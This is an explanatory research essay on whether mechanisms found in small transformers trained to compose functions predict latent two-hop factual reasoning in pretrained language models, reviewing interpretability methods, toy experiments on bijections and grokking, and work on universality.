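# Do toy function-composition mechanisms predict latent two-hop reasoning in pretrained language models?

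## Composing functions and composing facts in one forward pass

Latent two-hop reasoning is the ability of a language model to chain two facts into an answer without writing out the step that connects them. The usual example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that immediately replies "Yoko Ono" has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to his wife, although his name appears nowhere in the text. The most closely studied models often fail at this even when they answer each half correctly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this ability matters in practice because people can read a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour if the model has to write it down, but this check is weaker if the model can reason silently.

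In a separate line of research, researchers train very small models on artificial tasks of the same shape, in which the model gets a symbol and has to apply one function to it and then another. They can study the inside of such a network far more closely than that of a large language model, but it is much less clear whether the mechanisms they find predict anything about the Imagine question. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took apart models of at most two layers and found components ("induction heads") that explain how those models learn from earlier text in the prompt. They wrote that the idea stays at least partly relevant in much larger models. This precedent gives some reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that function-composition mechanisms will carry over too.

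### One trip through the layers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these vectors. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state.

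Each layer makes two kinds of addition to the residual stream. Its attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of the question can copy information from the position of "Imagine". Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention reaches only the current and earlier positions, and components communicate only through the residual stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32.

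A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. It runs each layer once, in a fixed order, so to answer a two-hop question the network must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose it looks up the performer of Imagine in layer 20 but can look up John Lennon's spouse only in layer 10. As Balesni and colleagues point out, layer 10 has already run by the time John Lennon is available, so the second lookup can't use the result of the first. An attention head in layer 10 can't get that result from another position in the text either, because it has access only to what lower layers have produced.

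A model can get around this constraint by writing out the intermediate answer. Each new token joins the input, and the next forward pass starts again from the first layer, so once "John Lennon" is in the text, layer 10 can use it. Intermediate steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning is the reasoning a model does inside its forward passes without writing such steps.

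### Two functions, two orders

A function assigns one output to each input. A bijection is a function in which each output comes from exactly one input, so it reshuffles the symbols. Composing two functions means feeding the output of one into the other, so g(f(x)) means applying f to x and then applying g to the result.

Let f and g be functions on the four symbols a, b, c and d. The function f maps a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a. The function g swaps a and b and leaves c and d unchanged.

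| x | f(x) | g(f(x)) | g(x) | f(g(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b | c |
| b | c | c | a | b |
| c | d | d | c | d |
| d | a | b | d | a |

Both composed functions are also bijections, but they give the same output only for c. Order matters in ordinary arithmetic too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes a task that adds 10 to a number and then doubles it, so 699 becomes 1418. Doubling first and then adding 10 gives 1408.

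A network that has memorised the values of f and g still has to learn g(f(x)). It can memorise the composed values as a third table, or it can compute f(x) and apply its learned g to the result. Both solutions give the same outputs on the training data, but only the second can generalise to compositions the network has never seen, so experimenters hold some compositions back for testing. They also vary what the small model has to output. In the direct format, it outputs only the final result. In the step-by-step format, it also outputs f(x), so each forward pass has to apply only one function.

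### The Imagine question as g(f(x))

The same notation fits the question about the song. Let x be Imagine, f "performer of" and g "spouse of". Then f(x) is John Lennon and g(f(x)) is Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, call Imagine the source entity, John Lennon the bridge entity and Yoko Ono the target entity. A two-hop question is any question in which one fact leads from the source to the bridge and another from the bridge to the target.

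Composing facts differs from composing functions in the toy task, even though both can be written in the same notation. "Performer of" is not a bijection, since John Lennon performed many songs. It also can't swap places with "spouse of", because a song has no spouse. And in the toy task every symbol can be both the result of one function and the input to the next, whereas a real name may appear in training text mostly in one of those roles. These differences might prevent a small model's solution from carrying over to pretrained models, but they don't settle whether it does.

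Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap on 18 tasks, some factual and some arithmetic or linguistic. The gap is the share of composed questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every single hop right. Each prompt held ten worked examples and then the question. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task.

A model can answer correctly by taking a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. The names "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" occur together in plenty of text, and a memorised link between them is enough to produce the answer. Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases from their 82,020 questions by testing each model on truncated prompts. For this example, they used "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either produced Yoko Ono. This filter catches crude shortcuts,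 but it can't rule out that a model memorised the answer to the full question from its training data.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can use facts that training stored in its weights or facts stated in the prompt. It has to look up a stored fact at some particular depth in the network, whereas attention can fetch the relevant words of a stated fact from earlier in the text. "Two-hop reasoning" covers both cases, but results from one are weak evidence about the other.

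Balesni and colleagues separated them by using invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, and asking in which city Russ's spouse was born. Their models could answer without a chain of thought when the prompt contained both facts, but not when they had learned the two from separate documents. This failure is called the two-hop curse. The Imagine question is about facts stored in the weights, as is everything below unless otherwise stated.

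For facts stored in the weights, it also matters how they appeared in training. Of the 693 chains of facts that Balesni and colleagues invented, 450 appeared in training both as single facts and as two-hop questions with answers. The other 243 appeared only as single facts, and the test questions came from these. Facts are exposed if they appeared in composed training examples and unexposed if they appeared only on their own. Many papers call these cases "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". The length of training can matter too. Some small networks begin to handle unseen cases only long after they have fitted their training data, an effect known as grokking.

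### Reading a hidden state

To find out whether a model goes through John Lennon on its way to Yoko Ono, researchers have to look at hidden states. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's output layer too early. If h is the hidden state after some layer, the model computes its final scores as

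scores = LayerNorm[h + everything the later layers add] × W,

where W is the output matrix and LayerNorm a rescaling step. The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

early scores = LayerNorm[h] × W.

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary for that hidden state. If "John" ranks near the top at the position of "Imagine" in a middle layer, this suggests the model has retrieved the performer. The method can work because each layer adds to the same running sum, so middle layers tend to represent words in roughly the same way as the last layer.

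The logit lens doesn't always show what a layer represents. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and the small OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. The logit lens also scores single tokens, so a name that spans several tokens has to be represented by its first one. If the logit lens shows no trace of the bridge entity, the model may have skipped it or may represent it in a form the lens misses.

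Conversely, a positive reading does not show that any later layer uses the information in the hidden state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the classifier recovered little, but changing the same parts flipped the answer.

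Two-hop questions show a similar pattern. Biran and colleagues inserted a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity, then checked which entity it described. This method is more powerful than the logit lens. Across six models, it recovered the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of the questions that the model answered correctly, and in 41% to 78% of those it got wrong despite knowing both facts. Recovering the bridge entity is therefore fairly weak evidence that the second hop will succeed.

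### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, by replacing that state with one from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the running example, we would run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Heartbreak Hotel is" and save its hidden states. We would then run it again with Imagine in place of Heartbreak Hotel, but overwrite one hidden state, say the one at the song title after layer 10, with the saved version. We would check whether the answer shifts from Yoko Ono towards Priscilla Presley, and repeat the test for other layers and positions.

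If the answer shifts, the saved state carried some difference between the two songs that later layers used, but the shift doesn't show which one. The state could hold Elvis Presley, only the song title with the performer still to be looked up, or even the finished answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested the last possibility by patching between tasks that share f and differ in g. They took a hidden state from a run that converts a word into the German for its opposite and put it into a run that converts a different word into the Spanish for its opposite. On average, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the score of the Spanish word for the opposite of the first run's word rose by 0.20. A state that held only a finished German answer would be unlikely to cause that rise. The German answer's score also rose, by 0.24, so the patch transferred more than the intermediate word.

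The direction of copying also changes what the test measures. Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. These are easy to confuse in a chain of two lookups. A late hidden state can restore the answer on its own because it already contains the results of every earlier layer, but this doesn't show where the lookups happened. The necessity test can also mislead, because if the network has a backup route to the answer, blocking the main one may have little visible effect.

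A patching result also holds only for the kinds of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that several interventions agree before anyone claims a circuit, a set of components that carries out a particular computation. Patching should restore the behaviour, removing the components should destroy it, and both effects should hold on fresh examples, which is a demanding standard even for a small model.

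### Three things "predict" could mean

The weakest claim, transfer of behaviour, is that large models succeed and fail on the same kinds of problem as small ones. For instance, both might do well when they write out the intermediate step and badly when they can't. Transfer of conditions means that these successes and failures have the same causes in training. For example, composition might fail in both because the facts involved were unexposed. Transfer of mechanism means that the internal computation is the same, including which stage produces f(x) and how the next stage uses it.

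Two models can fail the same two-hop question for different reasons, so it is usually a mistake to infer the cause from the failure alone. For example, two models might both correctly answer who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married, but fail when asked whom the performer of "Imagine" married. The first model might store "spouse of" facts in layers too early to be used after the first hop. The second might have its layers in the right order, but its first hop produces a representation of John Lennon that the "spouse of" lookup can't use. Both models would get the same score, but a second pass through the layers could fix the first and might not help the second.

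Correct answers are just as ambiguous, because even a single model seems to produce them in more than one way. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, Khandelwal and Pavlick saw the English opposite emerge in the middle layers, but they found no sign of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate step accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22).

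One of these claims can also be true while another is false. A large model could learn the small model's circuit from ordinary text, under training conditions very different from the toy experiment's. Or both models could fail on unexposed facts while using completely different circuits. The claim about behaviour therefore needs matched tests, the claim about training conditions needs controlled changes to the training data, and the claim about mechanism needs interventions on hidden states.

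## What small transformers learn when trained to compose bijections

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply up to five functions in a row, then tested them on combinations absent from the training data. The transformers were almost perfect when they could write out every intermediate result, but they usually failed when they had to give the final result directly, which corresponds to answering the Imagine question at once.

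### The task

Each input starts with task tokens, which name the functions to apply and their order. Six data tokens follow, each drawn from ten symbols. A bijection here is a table with ten entries, and the network has to look up each of the six symbols in it. If the symbols are digits and the table adds 1 (with 9 becoming 0), then 3 1 4 1 5 9 becomes 4 2 5 2 6 0. Most possible tables have no such simple rule, so the network has to memorise each one entry by entry.

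In the main experiments, a composition has five slots. Each slot has its own four bijections, and any slot can also hold the identity function, which leaves the symbols unchanged. That makes 21 functions in total. Choosing one of the five options for each slot gives 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions, which Ramesh and colleagues call in-order because every function stays in its own slot. If any function can go in any slot, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million.

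Ramesh and colleagues trained a 12-layer nanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT architecture, on 100,000 sequences built from a limited set of compositions. They then measured its accuracy on 1,000 inputs for each composition, as the share of the six output symbols it got right. Guessing would score about 10%.

In the direct format, the network still outputs its six symbols one at a time, but it must apply the whole chain of functions in a single forward pass to compute each one.

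### Which compositions generalise

| Format | Functions composed | Possible compositions | Number in training | Did the network generalise to the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | 3,125 | About 100 | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Direct | Five bijections | 3,125 | 2,000 | No |
| Direct | Two bijections | 625 | 500 | No |
| Direct | One bijection and one permutation | 625 | 250 | Yes |

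The step-by-step result depends on both the architecture and the training data. Ramesh and colleagues gave the same task to LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. Several reached 99% or more on the 50 compositions in their training data, but none got above 29% on new ones. Transformers also needed some composed examples. When trained on each function only on its own, with the identity in the other four slots, the network did poorly on compositions of four or five functions, even though it could write out every step.

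A chain of five functions is a much harder test than a two-hop question, so the failure in the second row might be weak evidence about two hops. In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues tested the closer case, using two slots with 25 bijections each. They trained the network directly on 500 of the 625 combinations, and it still failed on the other 125. Each function appeared in 20 training combinations on average, so the network had plenty of exposure to every function.

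The last row is the exception. A permutation in this experiment rearranges the six positions without changing the symbols. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that the direct format works here because the two functions act on separate features of the input, position and value. The order of the functions doesn't matter. If we add 1 to each digit of 3 1 4 1 5 9 and then reverse the row, we get 0 6 2 5 2 4, and reversing first gives the same answer. In principle, attention can fetch the symbol from the right position, and an MLP can then look it up in the bijection's table, so the network doesn't have to feed the result of one table into another. A two-hop question does require this, since "performer of" and "spouse of" are both lookups, so the two-bijection experiment is the closer comparison.

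Even that comparison is loose, because the compositionality gap in large models counts only questions for which the model gets both single hops right, while the direct-format training data rarely shows a function on its own. Only 20 of the 3,125 five-slot compositions apply exactly one bijection, and a random sample of 2,000 would include about 13 of them. The network may therefore have failed partly because it never learned some of the functions separately, whereas a large model that can name John Lennon's spouse already knows that hop.

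### The mechanism in the step-by-step format

Ramesh and colleagues propose that, at each step, attention copies the name of the next function to the position of its input symbol, and the MLP looks up the result for that pair of function and symbol. The network writes the result into the text, and a later forward pass applies the following function to it.

They first showed that such a network can exist, by writing down suitable weights for a simplified transformer with one layer. Let x be the vector for the current symbol and F the vector for the name of the function. These vectors occupy separate dimensions, so attention can add F to x without losing either. The MLP has one hidden unit for each pair of function and symbol, and the unit for the current pair switches on. Its output is F(x) − x − F, so the residual stream becomes

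(x + F) + (F(x) − x − F) = F(x).

With 21 functions and ten symbols, this takes 210 hidden units. Trained networks needed about 500, and Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the extra units make training easier.

The trained networks fit this picture fairly well. In a one-layer model, which also generalised, each position attended only to the name of the function due next and the symbol to apply it to. Ramesh and colleagues also applied the output layer after every attention and MLP block, as in the logit lens. Accuracy jumped after MLP blocks and rarely rose after attention blocks. (One appendix figure caption attributes the jump to attention, but this contradicts the text and is probably a slip.) In the 12-layer model, the jumps came in the last few layers.

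This evidence is suggestive, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't intervene on the network by patching hidden states or removing components, so they didn't test whether it depends on the steps they describe. They also suspect that deeper networks spread the functions over several layers, in which case the one-layer picture would be a simplification.

A more serious limitation is that this mechanism doesn't perform latent composition. Each forward pass applies only one function, as if a large model wrote "John Lennon" and then looked up his spouse in a later pass. The networks that had to compose two bijections in a single forward pass didn't generalise, so they probably contained no general circuit for doing so.

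### A circuit for functions defined in the prompt

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found a circuit that combines two pieces of information inside a network, and tested it with interventions. But the prompt supplied both pieces, so the network didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

Each of their prompts defines some symbols as colours, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink. It also demonstrates a function with an example, such as "A S D = pink red", where S swaps the colours of its two arguments. The question could then be "B S A", and the answer would be "red blue". The definitions change from prompt to prompt, so memorising them doesn't help. The model had a two-layer encoder to read the prompt and a two-layer decoder to write the answer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 98% of 2,000 new ones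 correctly.

The circuit matches positions using two branches. The first labels each colour with its position in the question. At the definition "A = red", an attention head attends from A to the A in "B S A" and copies its position, "third". Another head copies this label to "red". The second branch determines which position supplies each colour of the answer. In the worked example, the first colour of the answer is pink, which belongs to D, the third item in "A S D", so the first colour of the new answer should also come from the third item. A final head in the decoder attends to the colour labelled "third", which is red, and copies it to the output.

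Tang and colleagues traced these connections by path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another while holding the receiver's other inputs fixed. When they removed the heads that carry the position labels, the labels disappeared from the later heads. When they swapped only the position information for A and B at the start of the first branch, the final head's attention moved from red to blue, as the proposed circuit predicts. The swap didn't fully control the model's answers, because several other heads do similar jobs.

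This evidence for a mechanism is much stronger than Ramesh and colleagues' evidence for theirs, but it concerns definitions in the prompt rather than facts stored in the weights. The task also resembles combining a bijection with a permutation, since S acts on positions and the colour definitions act on values. Tang and colleagues leave open whether larger models have similar circuits.

### Why one forward pass may need two copies of a function

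Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the direct format to the fixed order of layers, which can also prevent a model from answering a two-hop question. A network that applies F in layer 3 and G in layer 6 can compute G(F(x)) in one forward pass, but not F(G(x)). To compute both, the network needs a second copy of one of the functions, such as another F in layer 9.

The same reasoning applies to a larger set of functions. If a network has to compose every pair in both orders, at most one function can have only one copy, because the network could compose two such functions in only one order, or in neither if they shared a layer. If the network also has to compose each function with itself, every function needs two copies. For chains of L functions in any order, Ramesh and colleagues construct a network with L layers, each with a table for every function.

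A transformer's layers have separate weights, so learning F in layer 3 doesn't put F in layer 9. For the network to learn F in both places, the training data would have to show F both early and late in a chain. In the step-by-step format, one copy is enough because each function gets its own forward pass.

This leads to an estimate of how much training data each format needs. Ramesh and colleagues assume that attention always picks out the right functions and that the network learns a function as soon as one training composition contains it. The question then becomes the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. For n functions, the average is

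n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows roughly like n log n. In the step-by-step format, each composition supplies L functions towards a single collection, so the network needs about (n log n)/L compositions. In the direct format, each layer has to complete its own collection, so it needs about n log n. By this estimate, the direct format should need about L times as many training compositions, or five times as many for chains of five.

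The argument about order is sound for functions that exist only at particular depths. It would apply to large language models if they store facts only at particular depths, and a later section examines whether they do. The argument is a weaker explanation for the failures of Ramesh and colleagues' own networks.

### Why missing copies don't explain the failure

The direct-format networks that failed had to handle only in-order compositions. Each bijection belonged to one slot, so the network never had to apply it both before and after another function. It could have applied the five slots' bijections in order, each in later layers than the last, without needing a second copy of any bijection. The estimate of the training data assumes that any function can appear in any slot, which wasn't true in this experiment.

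In the actual experiment, each slot has five options, counting the identity, so it takes about 11 random compositions on average to see every option for one slot and about 18 to see every option for all slots. The network trained on 2,000 and still failed. This seems to rule out missing copies as the reason, though Ramesh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from their in-order design. They say the likely cause is optimisation, meaning that a general solution exists but training doesn't find it.

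There is fairly strong evidence that a solution exists. For three functions in the direct format, Ramesh and colleagues construct a three-layer network in which each layer applies one function and passes the result to the next. Their construction simplifies the transformer by omitting the rescaling steps and handling only one data token. But the same pattern would need only five layers for five functions, and the trained network had 12.

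Theoretical work on functions given in the prompt also suggests that composing two functions doesn't take many layers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small one-layer transformer can't compose two such functions, even with unlimited precision, whereas two layers can be enough. For longer chains, the number of layers needed depends on whether attention can look ahead. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) reviews a proof that small transformers need k layers for one version of the k-function task if each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in GPT models. Without that restriction, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. Ramesh and colleagues' conjecture that the direct format needs a number of layers proportional to the length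 of the chain fits the result for GPT-style attention. With or without the restriction, a 12-layer network should have enough depth to compose two bijections.

It is less clear why training misses the general solution. One possible reason is that memorising is easy in this task, because the composition of any number of bijections is itself a table with ten entries. If 100,000 training sequences cover 2,000 compositions, each composition appears about 50 times with six symbols each time, which gives about 300 examples for each ten-entry table. The network can fit the training data by learning 2,000 separate tables, but these would not help it compute the remaining 1,125 compositions.

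Ramesh and colleagues point to another difficulty with the direct format, which is that the network has to recover the individual functions from their combined effects. They compare this to a hard problem in group theory. In the step-by-step format, accuracy fell when they made the network very deep, which suggests trouble with optimisation.

These experiments don't show that longer training would also fail. The networks went through their training data 100 times, or about 20,000 updates at the batch size the paper gives. If grokking would have set in later, stopping too early partly explains the failures.

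Small transformers don't always fail on new combinations. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained transformers on chains of two operators and held out some pairs of operators for testing. Accuracy was 73% for one held-out pair and 53% for another, while a nearest-neighbour method and a plain MLP scored 0% on all 49 pairs. Probes of the first encoder layer identified the second operator with 83% to 85% accuracy and the first with 49% to 71%. A layer can encode which operator comes next without the model having computed the intermediate result, so these probes don't reveal a circuit for composition.

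Networks can also fail on a new order of functions for reasons unrelated to the number of copies they have of each function. Ramesh and colleagues tested out-of-order compositions in the step-by-step format, where a single copy of each function is enough. Networks trained only on in-order compositions didn't generalise to functions in unfamiliar slots. Adding 100 out-of-order compositions to the training data helped only partly, and accuracy fell as more functions moved out of place. So if a model can compose two functions in one order but not the other, we can't conclude that it lacks a second copy.

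### Learning long compositions from short ones

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study the difference between having a solution and learning it in a case where they can prove results about both. Their task alternates between permutations that the network has to learn and permutations that the prompt supplies. All of them act on N items, so they are bijections in the sense of the earlier experiments. For an input x, the target is

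σₖ(πₖ( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … )).

The π permutations stay the same throughout training, so the network can store them in its weights. The σ permutations appear in the prompt and change with each example. A k-fold composition contains 2k permutations, half of which are hidden π permutations.

When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute the full composition exactly. It needs so few layers because it processes different parts of the chain in parallel. The first layer computes σᵢ(πᵢ(j)) for every pair i and every item j. The second layer joins neighbouring pairs, so that each position holds the result of two steps, the third joins those into four steps, and so on. Five layers are therefore enough for k = 16, a chain of 32 permutations. This method requires the σ permutations to be in the prompt and attention to run in both directions, so a GPT-style model can't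 simply use it for facts stored in its weights.

Learning this solution is much harder than writing it down. Wang and colleagues analyse learners that receive approximate averages over the training data, a standard way to model gradient descent. If such a learner sees only full k-fold examples, either the number of queries it makes or the precision it needs grows exponentially with k. In practice, this suggests that training would take an exponential amount of time or data, even though roughly Nk examples contain enough information to determine the hidden permutations. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because partial solutions are uncorrelated with the right answer, so the training signal doesn't reflect the progress of a network that has learned only some of the permutations.

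Including shorter compositions in the training data removes this obstacle. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the task from a feasible amount of data if training starts with one-fold examples and then moves to two-fold, four-fold and longer ones. The network learns the hidden permutations in the first stage, then learns to combine results it can already compute in each later stage. Training on all the lengths at once also works, because a later layer gets almost no useful signal until the one before it has learned its part. These proofs cover a simplified transformer with only attention layers and some weights fixed in advance to match the solution.

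A more standard transformer, with MLPs and learned embeddings, failed on the four-fold task when all its training examples were four-fold, but succeeded when the 100,000 examples were an even mixture of one-, two- and four-fold compositions.

This could explain much of the difference between the formats in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments. The step-by-step format gives the network a target after every function, so it can learn each function separately. The direct format gives only the final target, and its training compositions came from random subsets with few short chains. A follow-up experiment could use the direct format to train a network on each bijection alone and on some of the two-bijection compositions. If the network then composed new pairs correctly, the original failure would look like a problem with the training data, and researchers could analyze the resulting circuit.

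The theorem explains less about the two-bijection failure, because exponential growth in k makes long chains very hard to learn but doesn't imply that a chain of two is hard. The two networks may also fail for different reasons. Wang and colleagues change the σ permutations with every example, so their network can't memorise compositions, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' network can easily do so.

Large language models are already trained on many of the easy examples, because ordinary text states single facts over and over. If they fail at two-hop questions for lack of suitable training data, the missing examples are more likely to be ones that combine facts.

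## The view that the small-model mechanism carries over

Ramesh and colleagues justified analyzing a one-layer transformer by citing the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks of different sizes are likely to learn similar functions from the same data. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis holds, findings from small models will transfer to the large models people use. If it fails, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but they would do better to develop automated methods for studying large models directly.

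The hypothesis is about networks trained on similar data, but a toy model and a large language model differ in their data as well as their size. A small model's circuit is therefore more likely to carry over if its training resembles the relevant part of pretraining. For two-hop questions, this means training the small model on many separate facts and some of their combinations.

### Tests of universality in small networks

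Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to take two elements of a mathematical group, a and b, and output their product ab. One of the groups consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Each rearrangement is a bijection, so the network has to compose two bijections in one forward pass, and it learned to do this for pairs outside its training data. The direct-format networks of Ramesh and colleagues did not learn to do this, but the group task is easier in one respect, because the network can look up a and b in parallel and then combine them.

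The proposed algorithm turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. The simplest case is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where each number becomes a rotation. Rotating by a and then by b is the same as rotating by a + b, so the score for a possible answer c is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that the network settles on during training. This score is highest when c is the correct sum. For rearrangements of five items the matrices are bigger, but the steps are the same.

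Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starting points for each. When they removed the main matrix product from the MLP's activity in one network trained on the 120 rearrangements, the network's loss (its error on the task) rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. However, networks with the same architecture and data learned different sets of matrices depending on their random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but not strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits.

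Researchers dispute even whether networks learn a shared algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe two challenges to this idea in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit. Zhong and colleagues reported that networks can learn modular addition in two ways, either by adding angles ("Clock") or by averaging two points on a circle ("Pizza").

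The second challenge now looks weaker. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues released. They found that the inputs to a group of related neurons formed the same flat disc in both the Clock and the Pizza network. They argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm but carry it out differently.

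If this is right, universality is more plausible for general strategies than for the details of circuits. A large model might then find the bridge entity before looking up the second fact, as a small one does, but use different layers and representations. But these experiments compared small networks with each other on the same arithmetic tasks, and Chughtai and colleagues say they didn't explore whether their results apply to larger models on practical tasks.

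### A small network that composes facts

The toy experiment closest to the Imagine question comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (not the team that studied easy-to-hard training). They generated 2,000 artificial entities and gave each one 20 random facts, such as "entity 5 is linked to entity 80 by relation 12". The network was trained on all 40,000 of these single facts and on two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The other 5%, the unexposed facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

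A two-hop input has three tokens: the source entity, the first relation and the second relation. In the running example, these would be "Imagine", "performer of" and "spouse of", and the network would have to output "Yoko Ono" immediately. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch. In one main setting, they trained it on about 274,000 composed facts, or 7.2 for every exposed single fact.

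The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of exposed facts never exceeded 9.2%. In a clear case of grokking, that accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. The network never improved on combinations of unexposed facts, even after 2 million steps.

Such long training isn't always necessary. With 18 composed facts for every single-hop fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations of exposed facts before it had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues added entities but kept this ratio fixed, generalisation didn't start any earlier relative to fitting. The proportion of composed examples seems to matter more than the total amount of data.

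### The two-stage circuit and its causal evidence

In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the hidden state at the position of "performer of" contains the bridge entity (John Lennon in the running example), and the state at "spouse of" contains the second relation. The upper layers use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact, and the answer appears after layer 8. The step-by-step mechanism for bijections lacked this kind of latent composition.

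Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by activation patching on 300 composed examples from the training data. They changed the first relation, saved the layer-5 state at its position, and inserted it into a run on the original input. Then they counted how often the network's answer changed. The state had very little effect when the network had just fitted its training data, but its effect grew substantially during grokking.

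The logit lens showed the bridge entity at this position throughout grokking, including at the start, when the network mostly didn't use it. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first memorised the composed facts directly and built the second lookup later.

This is good evidence for a sequential circuit, partly because of the token order. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at "performer of" is computed without "spouse of" and can't already contain the answer to this particular question. In the English question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the song, so a patched state at "Imagine" could already contain the answer. However, Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer, so their measure doesn't show that it changed to the one that fits the inserted bridge entity. They also didn't trace the circuit on fresh examples.

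They explain the switch from memorising to composing by how much each method has to store. A network that memorises everything must store the 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 composed ones. The two-stage circuit stores at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the method that stores less. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

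### Why it fails on unexposed facts

The two-stage circuit needs a copy of each second-hop fact in the upper layers, but training encourages the network to store a fact there only if it serves as a second hop during training, which unexposed facts never do. Wang and colleagues found that, for questions about unexposed facts, the bridge entity and the second relation still appeared in the right places at layer 5, so the first stage worked and the failure must have come later.

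The two-copies argument from the bijection experiments seems to explain the failure here. Wang and colleagues tried to fix it by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that any fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. The network then learned to compose unexposed facts, although much more slowly than exposed ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example to decide which of two people is younger. Both tasks require two facts, but here the network can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and after grokking it did generalise to unexposed facts. So the failure on two-hop questions arises because one lookup depends on the result of another, not from a general inability to combine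 unexposed facts.

If this mechanism carries over to pretrained models, making them bigger won't necessarily fix the problem. Larger versions of Wang and colleagues' network learned in fewer steps but generalised in the same way. Splitting each entity's name into two tokens, as often happens with real names, delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is abstract and some distance from practice, but think its mixture of single facts and facts derived from them resembles pretraining in some ways.

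### Early signs in pretrained models

The first evidence of a similar route in large models dates from 2024 and concerns models that are now several generations old. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. They measured internal signs of each hop instead of counting correct answers, which shortcuts can also produce (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024).

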